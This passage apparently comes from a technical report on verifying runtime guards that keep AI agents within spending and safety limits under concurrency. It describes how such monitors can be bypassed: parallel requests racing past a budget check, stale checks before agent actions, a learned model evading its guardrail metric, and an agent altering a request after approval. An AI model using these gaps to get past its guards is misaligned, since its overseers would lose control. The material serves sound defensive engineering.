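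The total is shared mutable state, meaning data that more than one program or thread can read and at least one can change. (A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that a program runs at the same time.) Two calls with three steps each can interleave in 20 orders, and the limit holds only in the two where one call finishes before the other starts. The guard finishes so quickly that those two orders are by far the most common in practice, so ordinary tests rarely find the fault. An agent that sends many requests at once makes the other 18 more likely. Ten simultaneous requests for 40 could bring the total to 460.

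### The line of the proof that fails

The sequential proof shows that if the guard allows an amount a, then a ≤ L − sₖ, where L is the limit and sₖ is the total so far. But the guard checks a ≤ L − r, where r is the total it read. The two conditions are equivalent only if r still equals sₖ when the guard acts. Call B read a total of 60, but the total was 90 by the time it wrote, so it had checked 30 ≤ 40 when the proof requires 30 ≤ 10.

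The Lean theorem `stays_within_limit` is still true, because it describes a function that takes one total and returns the next. Even the stored total of 90 is within the limit. The mistake is applying the theorem to overlapping calls.

Making the addition atomic, so that no other program can act partway through it, does not solve the problem, because the test still uses the old total. Call B would then add 30 to the current total and store 120, which is accurate but over the limit. A total over the limit could also bring back the wrap-round error in `limit - spent` if the guard lacks the extra test `spent <= limit`.

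A proof for overlapping programs has to meet an extra condition, which Susan Owicki and David Gries set out in 1976 and called interference freedom. The invariant must survive every step that other programs can take, and so must any other fact the guard relies on, for as long as it relies on it. If P is such a fact and T is a step that another program can take while P matters, the engineer has to prove that

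if P holds before T, then P holds after T.

For call B, P is the condition 30 ≤ 100 − s, where s is the real total. T is call A's payment, which raises s from 60 to 90 and makes P false.

A refund of 20 lowers s, so P stays true. If the refund arrives between the guard's read and its write, however, the guard stores 90 when the real total is 70, and later blocks some payments it should allow. If the treasurer instead cuts the limit from 100 to 80 between the read and the write, P becomes 30 ≤ 20, which is false, and the guard allows a payment that breaks the new limit. The engineer therefore needs a list of every program that can change the total or the limit, and of the changes each can make. Installing another such program later can invalidate the proof, even if the guard's code is unchanged.

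A guard can share state in four ways:

- Simultaneous calls of one guard share its records, such as the total above.
- The guard and the outside world share the facts it checks, such as a price or a bank balance.
- Several guards can share settings, so that one guard changes what another reads.
- The guard and the learned component influence each other, because the component's behaviour affects the guard's inputs and the guard's decisions affect what the component does next.

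### What the eBPF verifier checks about shared maps

An eBPF version of the spending guard would keep its total in a map, which other eBPF programs and ordinary processes can share. *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) explains that a successful look-up returns a pointer the program can use to change the value in place. Two calls on different processors can therefore hold pointers to the same total.

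The verifier protects the kernel's own data by requiring programs to change it through helpers that coordinate access. It also lets a program hold only one lock at a time, so that two programs can't each wait forever for a lock the other holds. A data race occurs when two threads use the same data at the same time without coordination and at least one of them changes it. Gbadamosi and colleagues explain that the verifier does not look for data races on map values, because these don't threaten the kernel's integrity.

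This division of labour is reasonable for memory safety. The verifier assumes that a number loaded from a map could be anything, so the program has to test it before using it as an index. The tested copy is in a register, where no other program can change it. AKTS shares a map safely for a similar reason. Whatever integer the agent writes, the kernel runs either a verified scheduler or the default. Policy compliance, however, depends on the map values themselves.

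Suppose one map entry holds both the total and the limit. At the start of a month, an ordinary process resets the total from 90 to 0 and then cuts the limit from 100 to 50. A guard that runs between these two writes reads a total of 0 and a limit of 100, so it allows a payment of 80. Both reads are within bounds, but the guard has combined the new month's total with the old month's limit.

Tools that prove more than the eBPF verifier does may also ignore simultaneous access to shared state. *Synthesizing Safe and Efficient Kernel Extensions for Packet Processing* (2021) presents K2, which generates more efficient versions of eBPF programs and checks that they are equivalent to the originals. K2's model of maps leaves out simultaneous access, so the guarantee covers shared maps only when the programs use locks to access them one at a time.

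BPFENCE compiles security policies into eBPF programs. Its policy against intruders becomes three programs that share a map and run on every processor. Galletta explicitly assumes that updates to the monitor's state are atomic, and the generated code uses the kernel's atomic operations for any update that reads a value and writes it back. Much of BPFENCE's state is also easier to share than a running total. For example, the flag that records whether a process has read a key only changes from 0 to 1 during the life of the process, so if two programs set it at once, neither update is lost.

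Programs can interfere with each other even when they never write to the same entry. The kernel reuses process numbers, so BPFENCE clears a process's history when the process exits. Otherwise, a new process could inherit the history of an old one. BPFENCE's map of pending deadlines has a fixed size, and when it is full, it discards the least recently used entry. A burst of activity by some processes can therefore erase a deadline that belongs to another. The implementation matches the proved monitor only while all active deadlines fit in the map.

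### Guardrails for learned parts of an operating system

Some guards rely on shared state by design. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "guardrails" for learned components inside an operating-system kernel, such as models that predict disk delays or decide where to place data in memory. A kernel developer writes each guardrail in three parts, and a compiler would turn these into a monitor that runs in the kernel as an eBPF program or a kernel module.

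The trigger determines when to check. It is either a timer or a call to a particular function. The rule is the condition to check, such as "latency is at most 20 milliseconds". If the rule fails, the monitor takes one of four kinds of action:

- REPORT records the violation for later analysis.
- REPLACE switches from the learned component to a known, safe function, which is the fallback.
- RETRAIN starts training on newer data.
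- DEPRIORITIZE lowers the priority of some tasks or ends them, to free resources.

Many rules depend on measurements from several parts of the kernel. For example, a monitor that checks the average delay of page faults needs data from every place in the kernel that can cause a page fault. The framework therefore has a global feature store, where any part of the system can write a value with SAVE and read it with LOAD. Without a shared store, developers would have to repeat the data collection in each guardrail.

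Saxena and colleagues demonstrate the idea on LinnOS, which uses a learned model to predict whether a solid-state drive will handle a request quickly. If the model predicts a slow response, LinnOS withdraws the request and sends it to another drive with a copy of the data. A false submit is a request that the model predicted would be fast but that turned out to be slow. The guardrail checks the rate of false submits once a second and disables the model if the rate exceeds 0.05. The slides from the talk by Saxena and colleagues also give the matching changes inside LinnOS. Simplified, the two programs are:

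```
guardrail, once a second:
    if false_submit_rate > 0.05:
        ml_enabled = false

LinnOS, while handling requests:
    if ml_enabled:
        use the model's prediction
    update false_submit_rate
```

Each program writes a value that the other reads. In the published test, the average delay was lower after the guardrail disabled the model than in a run of LinnOS without the guardrail. This single demonstration is evidence that the mechanism can help, but the paper contains no proof about the monitor.

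### What can happen between two readings

An engineer could easily prove that the guardrail sets `ml_enabled` to false whenever it reads a rate of false submits above 0.05, but this would not prove that the rate stays below 0.05. Suppose the drive handles 100,000 requests a second, and just after a reading the workload changes so that half the requests become false submits. LinnOS will make about 50,000 false submits before the next reading.

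The delay can be longer, or the problem can go unnoticed, depending on how LinnOS calculates the rate. If it averages over the whole run, the rate responds slowly to new errors. After a million requests with 1% false submits, it would take about 89,000 more requests, half of them false submits, to push the average above 5%. If LinnOS instead averages over the last tenth of a second, the rate responds quickly, but a burst of errors that ends 0.2 seconds before a reading doesn't affect that reading. The guardrail is correct in both cases, since it only compares the stored number with 0.05.

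A developer could check the rule at every request by using a function call as the trigger, but this takes more processor time. Saxena and colleagues suggest future work on checking a rule only when data that affect it have changed. Even then, LinnOS might read `ml_enabled` just before the guardrail sets it to false and use one more prediction. This could slow one request in LinnOS, but a payment guard with the same design could let through one forbidden payment.

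### Guards that undo each other's corrections

When a kernel has several guardrails, preventing one violation can cause another. Saxena and colleagues warn that the system may then oscillate between the two. Suppose a developer adds a second guardrail to LinnOS that enables the model whenever the average delay exceeds 200 microseconds. The delay is 250 microseconds with the model off and 150 with it on, but with the model on, the false-submit rate is 0.08.

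| Second | Model before the check | Rule that fails | What the guardrail writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | False-submit rate is at most 0.05 | `ml_enabled = false` |
| 2 | Off | Average delay is at most 200 microseconds | `ml_enabled = true` |
| 3 | On | False-submit rate is at most 0.05 | `ml_enabled = false` |

Both guardrails work as written, but the model switches on and off every second because neither setting satisfies both rules on this drive. A solver could find the conflict in advance, but only if the engineer also gave it formulas for how the drive behaves with and without the model, since the rules alone don't contradict each other. Schneider's result about combining monitors doesn't help here, because these guardrails change a setting instead of stopping a program.

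A single guardrail can oscillate. The published example never turns the model back on, so a developer might add a rule that does so when the false-submit rate is at most 0.05. A disabled model makes no predictions, so it makes no false submits. If LinnOS keeps updating a recent average, the rate soon falls to zero, and the guardrail enables the model again although nothing has improved. If LinnOS stops updating the rate while the model is off, the rate stays at 0.08 and the guardrail never turns the model back on.

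### When the learned component affects the guard's inputs

The rate in the feature store measures only one kind of model mistake, the false submit. A model that predicts "slow" for every request never makes a false submit, so its rate is zero and the guardrail never acts, even though LinnOS withdraws every request and sends it elsewhere. A change in workload could have the same effect, so the model doesn't have to be malicious. Saxena and colleagues also describe rules that compare the learned component's performance with a simple baseline, which could catch this failure.

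Other programs can also influence the inputs. Saxena and colleagues note that a malicious process might deliberately cause violations to trigger repeated retraining of the model, so developers have to protect the RETRAIN action from abuse.

The guard also influences the learned component. If the spending guard blocks a payment of 50, the agent may try 40 or look for a cheaper supplier, neither of which it would have proposed without the guard. Ray (2026) argues in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once blocking changes later proposals, recordings made without the guard may not show how often it will miss harmful actions or block good ones. This weakens replay tests such as those used with NOMOS and Greenlight. It does not affect the proof that the spending guard keeps to its limit, because the proof covers every amount the agent could propose.

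### When the world changes after the check

Some changes never pass through any guard. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) divides the steps of a run into those the system controls and those it doesn't, and points out that a safeguard can suppress only the first kind. The safeguard therefore enforces a rule about the system's own actions and "not a state invariant". For example, if the company has spent 90 and the bank then charges a fee of 15 to the same budget, the total is 105, even though the guard correctly allowed every payment.

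A time-of-check to time-of-use gap is the interval between a check and the action it permits, during which the checked facts can change. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the classic example from operating systems. A program checks that it may use the file with a certain name, but by the time it opens the file by that name, the name refers to a different file.

Such gaps usually last a tiny fraction of a second in ordinary software, but they are longer for a language-model agent because it has to generate its next action after observing the situation. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between a screenshot and the resulting action on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23. During that time, an attacker or an ordinary update can change what the agent is about to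 act on.

In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an earlier call reads something that a later call relies on being unchanged. They counted these opportunities for failure by reading the correct sequence of calls for each task, and most may never lead to harm.

Jiang and colleagues instead arranged for web pages to change, and tested ten open-source browser agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. In one test, the instruction was to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600. The price rose from $500 to $700 between the agent's check and its purchase, and all ten agents bought the ticket anyway. Three agents that identify buttons by their place in the page's structure, instead of by screen position, coped with pop-ups and moving buttons. They too failed when a price changed or a code expired, because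 the right button can still have, for example, the wrong price next to it.

In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) isolate the effect of the changing world by giving an agent the same changing observations at the same times under two conditions. The agent succeeded in 96% of trials when the chance to act stayed open until it responded, but in only 29% when the chance could pass while it was still working. The drop shows how much a test that waits for the agent can overstate its performance, though they chose tasks in which timing matters.

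Failures in agents' own software give a rough idea of how common the problem is outside such tests. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3% of the failures it studied to tools that gave the agent information that was out of date, didn't exist or belonged to a different target. Because the figure combines all three causes, it is only an upper bound on the share due to out-of-date information. A survey of security for coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only two papers on these gaps, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues.

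### Checking again just before the action

The obvious defence is to repeat the check as late as possible. Jiang and colleagues record changes to a page while the agent is planning, and cancel the action if any are relevant. Xu compares the screen and window layout with their earlier state before each action. Lilienthal and Hong combine rewritten prompts, automatic detection of risky pairs of tool calls, and "fused" tools that make both calls without returning to the language model in between.

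*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small learned model to monitor the screen. When the model flags a relevant change, fixed rules interrupt the agent's reasoning or cancel its action. Chen and Wang's method keeps the agent's intended action but updates details such as the click position.

| Defence | Measured effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues: page check | Test cases that went wrong fell from 14 of 14 to none | A gap of about 0.13 seconds |
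| Xu: screen and window check | Stopped all 180 harmful changes of two visible kinds | Almost every change that left the screen looking the same |
| Lilienthal and Hong: three methods together | Vulnerable runs fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds | The remaining 8% of runs, and the shorter gap |
| Su and colleagues: learned watcher | Success on changing web tasks rose from 39.5% to 44.2% | Changes the watcher misses |
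| Chen and Wang: updated click | Success at clicking a moving balloon rose from 0% to 100% | Changes after the click is final |

Jiang and colleagues also tried warning the agent in its prompt that pages might change, but this made no measurable difference. In Lilienthal and Hong's study, automatic detection found only 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The late checks did much better in their own tests, but they can also stop legitimate work. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as a new advertisement, can trigger theirs.

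A late check also detects changes only in the state it compares. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes a deterministic guard that runs immediately before a click. It compares the desktop size, the open windows, their order and the active window with their state at the last screenshot. If any of these has changed, the guard blocks the click and sends the agent a new screenshot. It would not detect a price that changed inside the same window.

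These measurements mostly cover the interval between the agent's observation and its action. A guard's own interval can be much shorter, but only if its adapter fetches the facts again. If the guard takes the ticket's price from the agent's proposal, it compares the old price of $500 with the $600 limit and allows a purchase at $700, however quickly it runs. If the adapter reads the price from the seller just before the purchase, the guard can miss only changes made in the last fraction of a second.

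Shortening the gap between check and purchase makes accidents rarer but does not restore the proof. Suppose a price changes at random times, on average once every ten minutes. With a gap of 6.51 seconds, the price will change during the gap in about 11 of 1,000 purchases. With a gap of 0.13 seconds, it will do so in about one of 4,600.

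## How can the guarantee be restored when state is shared?

Two simultaneous payments of 30 broke the limit because each call of the guard read the total, tested it and wrote it back in separate steps. The simplest repair is to make the check and the update a single step that no other program can interrupt. Processors have an instruction for this, called compare-and-swap, which takes a memory location, an expected value and a new value. If the location still holds the expected value, the instruction writes the new one. Otherwise it changes nothing and reports failure.

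```
guard(amount):
    repeat:
        old = spent
        if old > limit or amount > limit - old:
            return BLOCK
        if compare_and_swap(spent, old, old + amount):
            return ALLOW
```

Both calls read a total of 60 and pass the test. Call A swaps 60 for 90 and allows its payment. Call B's swap fails because the total is now 90 instead of 60, so B starts again. This time the payment would bring the total to 120, so B blocks it.

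The new loop needs its own termination proof. A swap fails only if another program has changed the total since the guard read it. If the total can only rise, `limit - old` falls by at least 1 after each failure, so it is a ranking function. If 40 is left to spend, the swap can fail at most 40 times in one call. If refunds can lower the total, this argument no longer holds, and a call could in principle retry forever on a busy system. The guard should then stop after a fixed number of attempts and block the payment.

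Databases offer the same protection through transactions, which group several reads and writes so that they take effect together or not at all. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) ran 256 competing transfers against a team budget with room for 50. When the program looked up the total and passed it to Cedar with each request, an average of 80.8 transfers went through. When the check and the transfer ran in one transaction that locked the budget, exactly 50 did. Locking only the accounts would not have been enough, because transfers from different accounts can draw on the same budget.

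Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, requires each rule and action to declare which data it uses, and locks only those data. They prove that every run then has the same decisions and effects as some run in which the calls happen one at a time, each checked against the state just before it takes effect. This restores the sequence of totals s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the spending guard's induction needs. The theorem assumes that the declarations are complete and that no program changes the data by another route.

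Locking only the declared data also lets unrelated transfers run at the same time. When each transfer did 10 milliseconds of work while holding its lock, MasuGate completed 86.4 transfers a second, compared with 52.7 for a single lock on the whole system. With no added work, the single lock was slightly faster.

A transaction can't cover a payment made by an outside bank, because the guard's total and the bank's ledger are in separate systems. A crash between the two updates leaves them inconsistent, and a missed deadline could too. Even without a crash, the bank's reply can get lost, so the guard has no record of whether the payment happened.

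Fusing two calls to an outside service into one tool doesn't solve this either, because it removes only the language model's delay between them. Lilienthal and Hong describe their fused tools as atomic, but a seller can still change a price between the two calls unless the service itself prevents it.

### Reserving the money before paying

A guard can protect the limit by reserving money before it contacts the bank. Let s be the money spent, r the money reserved for payments still in progress, and L the limit. The invariant becomes

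s + r ≤ L.

To allow a payment of 30, the guard checks the limit and adds 30 to r in one indivisible step before contacting the bank. If the bank confirms the payment, the guard moves 30 from r to s. If the bank refuses it, the guard subtracts 30 from r. Neither change increases r + s. A second request for 30 fails once the first reservation exists, because 60 + 30 + 30 = 120, which exceeds the limit.

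LEANGUARD's runtime protocol, as Sankar and colleagues describe it, uses reservations in this way:

1. The adapter takes a snapshot of the data that the decision depends on, with a digest, which is a short fingerprint computed from those data.
2. The evaluator allows or denies the call based on the snapshot and the history.
3. If the evaluator allows the call, the runtime records a reservation before it runs the tool.
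4. The runtime runs the tool and records the outcome as successful, failed or unknown.

The digest lets LEANGUARD detect when an approval is out of date. A customer's confirmation applies to one action, one set of arguments and one digest. If the order changes after the customer confirms, the digest no longer matches and the agent has to ask again.

A call with an unknown outcome keeps its reservation and any quota it used, and the runtime doesn't retry it automatically. Suppose an agent has spent 60 of a limit of 100, and the bank fails to answer a request for 30. If that payment had gone through and the guard released the reservation and allowed another 30, spending would reach 120. Keeping the reservation prevents this, but if the first payment failed, the agent can spend only 10 of the remaining 40 until someone checks with the bank. LEANGUARD's policy for the DTap benchmark is stricter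 and requires every earlier call to be resolved.

Many payment services let a guard safely resend a request whose outcome is unknown. The guard attaches a unique number to each payment and uses the same number when it resends the request. The service carries out at most one payment per number. This works only if the service supports such numbers and stores each one for as long as the guard might resend the request.

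LEANGUARD's theorem covers only part of this protocol. It proves that the evaluator allows a call only if the call, the facts from the snapshot and the recorded history together satisfy the policy, which includes having a matching confirmation that the agent hasn't already used. The theorem doesn't prove that the snapshot is accurate, that the data stay the same until the tool runs, or that the runtime correctly records what happened. The runtime must also make the decision and the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise, the evaluator could allow two calls against the same history before either reservation was recorded.

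Reservations are especially useful when a person must approve a payment. Peng and Wu tested a transfer that waited about a second for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competing transfer from the same budget arrived. A lock on the whole system kept the money available but delayed all the unrelated transfers. Releasing the lock and rechecking after approval let those transfers through, but the competing transfer used the money first, so the system had to reject the approved one. With a reservation, the unrelated transfers went through, the system immediately refused the competing transfer, and the approved transfer succeeded.

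### What to recheck at commit

Some actions make several changes that should take effect together. Staging keeps these changes separate from the real data until a final step, the commit, applies them. Tether does this for files. Staging lets the guard discard unfinished work, but it gives other programs more time to change the facts on which the guard based its decision.

At commit, the guard has to recheck every fact it relied on that another program could have changed. For a staged payment, these include the total, the limit, the list of blocked accounts, the agent's permission to pay and any manager's approval. The guard must also check that nobody has already made the payment. The recheck and the commit have to happen as one indivisible step.

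Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, show why that last condition matters. They tested 16 operations on a database, such as deleting a file or granting a role, while a second program changed the data. When they forced the change to happen between the check and the write, 45.5% of all decisions led to unsafe writes, the same as with no check at all. When the changes came at random times, the separate check let through at most 0.2%, so an ordinary test could easily make it look safe.

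The researchers also compared three kinds of check that form one step with the write:

| What the guard checks at commit | Unsafe writes in the main test | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Extra hazards stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| The record's version number is the same | 0% | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| The conditions for the action still hold | 0% | 0% | 0 of 5 |

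Suppose the agent stages a payment of 30 when the total is 60, and another payment of 5 then goes through. A version check blocks the staged payment because the record has changed. Checking the condition allows it because the new total would be 95, which is within the limit. Checking conditions therefore permits more useful work, but it protects only against problems someone has written down. The five extra hazards were requirements missing from the written conditions, such as an approval's expiry date. The version check caught the three that changed the same record, even though nobody had anticipated them.

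The version number must come from the guard's own records. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the language model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. For example, if a model reads version 17 but writes 18, and a harmful change then advances the record to version 18, the check passes. No unsafe writes occurred in the same test when the runtime supplied the number it had recorded.

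None of the three checks caught the two hazards whose relevant data were in another table. In one, the agent deletes a file just as another program adds a reference to it. Zheng and colleagues added a test for references to the deletion command, but all 100 deletions that overlapped with a new reference still went wrong because the database had evaluated the test on a snapshot taken before the reference appeared. Making both programs take the same lock before they checked or changed anything prevented all 100 errors and raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. Changing the guard alone is not enough, because every program that adds references must also use the lock.

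Like Tether, a guard that stages actions can't recall an email or a bank transfer once it has sent it.

### Removing the sharing

A shared total is safest when only one program can change it. The company can run the spending guard as a separate process that owns the total and takes requests from a queue. The guard finishes each request before starting the next, so the original sequential proof applies unchanged. It should copy each request into its own memory before checking it. Otherwise, an agent could propose a payment of 30, wait for the check, and then change the amount to 300.

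A single owner can become a bottleneck. If each decision takes a millisecond, the guard can make at most 1,000 a second. All payments also stop if the guard crashes. The company could instead divide the budget. With 40 left and two agents, each agent could have its own guard with a limit of 20. The guards share no state, and together they can't allow more than 40. However, neither agent can make a payment of 30, even if the other spends nothing.

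A separate process still depends on the operating system to keep other programs out of its memory. In a system based on seL4, engineers can put the guard and the agent in separate partitions. seL4 controls access with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens for using a particular piece of memory or communicating with a particular program. Without a capability for the guard's memory, the agent can't change the total. If only the guard's partition can use the network, every payment over the network must go through the guard, which provides complete mediation.

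seL4's developers have proved that the kernel enforces such restrictions on writing to memory. An engineer still has to hand out the capabilities correctly and make sure that devices such as network cards can't write directly to the guard's memory. Isolation also does nothing about state outside the machine, such as fees that the bank charges to the same budget.

### A rely-guarantee proof of the spending guard

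When programs share data, engineers can use rely-guarantee reasoning, which Cliff Jones introduced in the early 1980s. Each program has a rely condition, which limits the changes that other programs may make, and a guarantee condition, which limits its own changes. The engineer proves that each program meets its guarantee as long as the others satisfy its rely condition, then checks that each program's guarantee satisfies the rely conditions of the others. This avoids the need to compare every step of one program with every step of another, which the Owicki-Gries method requires.

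For the guard with compare-and-swap, let s be the stored total and L the limit. Let p be the sum of all approved payments, including the 60 already spent. No program stores p, because it exists only in the proof. The invariant is

p = s and s ≤ L.

The rely and guarantee conditions are the same here: every step preserves the invariant and leaves L unchanged. The proof goes through the guard's steps for an amount a:

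- Reading the total and testing the amount change no shared data, so they keep the guarantee.
- After a successful test, a ≤ L − old. Other programs can't make this false, because `old` is a private copy and L doesn't change.
- If the swap succeeds, s was equal to `old` at that moment. Both s and p rise by a, so they remain equal, and the new total is old + a ≤ L.
- If the swap fails, it changes nothing.

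All the other calls run the same code, so they keep the same guarantee. The limit therefore holds for any number of simultaneous calls.

The proof needs p, the sum of approved payments, because even the faulty guard keeps s, the stored total, within the limit. In that guard, call B overwrites s, already 90, with 90, while p rises from 90 to 120. This step breaks p = s, so the proof correctly fails.

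The proof also fails if the treasurer can change the limit while the guard runs, because that breaks the rely condition. One repair is to store the total and the limit in a single 64-bit number, so that one swap checks both. The policy must also change, because no guard can keep the total within the limit if the treasurer cuts it to 50 after the agent has spent 60. The guard can guarantee only that each payment kept the total within the limit at the time the guard approved it.

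### Concurrent separation logic and the xv6 kernel

Concurrent separation logic, which Peter O'Hearn and Stephen Brookes developed in the 2000s, makes such proofs manageable for larger programs by tracking which program owns each piece of data. A program may change data only while it owns that data. When no program is using a shared total, the total belongs to a lock. A program that acquires the lock also takes ownership of the total, and the verifier can assume that the total satisfies the invariant at that point. The program must restore the invariant before it releases the lock.

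A spending guard with a lock can read, test and write the total in separate steps. While it holds the lock, no other program can own the total, so the sequential proof applies to those steps.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) uses this method to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. The proof covers several processors running the kernel at once, interrupts arriving while it is working, disks writing directly to memory, and power failures. It applies to the kernel's machine code, so the trusted computing base includes the proof checker and the hardware model but not the C compiler.

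The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and its proof has about 1.6 million lines. That is roughly 240 lines of proof per line of code, about ten times the ratio for seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied heavily on AI agents to write the proof, and the project took 102 days, including building the framework. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the 102 days don't measure the agents' work. The researchers had to design the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

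The project found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the system. The project is strong evidence that researchers can now verify small concurrent systems in months, and a guard is much smaller than xv6. Maintaining such a proof is still a lot of work because even a small change to the source code can move instructions throughout the compiled kernel and break many proofs, which the agents then have to repair.

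### Deadlock and waiting

Locks protect the total, but a guard that uses one may not terminate. To acquire a simple lock, a program repeatedly tries to change a memory location from 0 to 1 until it succeeds. The loop has no counter that limits the number of attempts, and it ends only if the current holder releases the lock. The guard's termination therefore depends on other programs.

The xv6 proof covers only safety, so it doesn't settle this question. Kaashoek and Zeldovich explain that even a processor that jumps to the same instruction forever is safe in their logic. A guard that waited forever for a lock could satisfy the same kind of theorem, since it would never approve a forbidden payment.

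Deadlock occurs when programs wait for each other in a circle. Suppose each payment must fit both a team budget and a company budget, and each budget has its own lock. One guard locks the team budget and then tries to lock the company budget. Another does the same in the opposite order. If each gets its first lock, neither can get its second, and both wait forever.

Engineers can prevent deadlock by numbering the locks and requiring every program to take them in increasing order. A program then only ever waits for a lock with a higher number than any it holds. Programs cannot wait for each other in a circle, because the lock numbers would have to rise at every step and still return to the starting number. The eBPF verifier also prevents such circles by limiting each program to one lock at a time.

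Even without deadlock, waiting can make a guard miss its deadline. The earlier rule scan took at most 5,200 nanoseconds and had a deadline of 10,000. Suppose eight processors call the guard at once, and each must hold the same lock for its whole scan. If callers get the lock in order of arrival, the last one waits up to 7 × 5,200 = 36,400 nanoseconds and finishes after as many as 41,600, more than four times its deadline.

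If nobody can change the rules during the scan, the guard needs the lock only to check and update the total. Suppose that takes 100 of the 5,200 nanoseconds. The last caller then waits at most 700 nanoseconds and finishes within 5,900. This bound requires a lock that serves callers in order. With the simple lock, any waiting processor may get it next, so one could wait forever.
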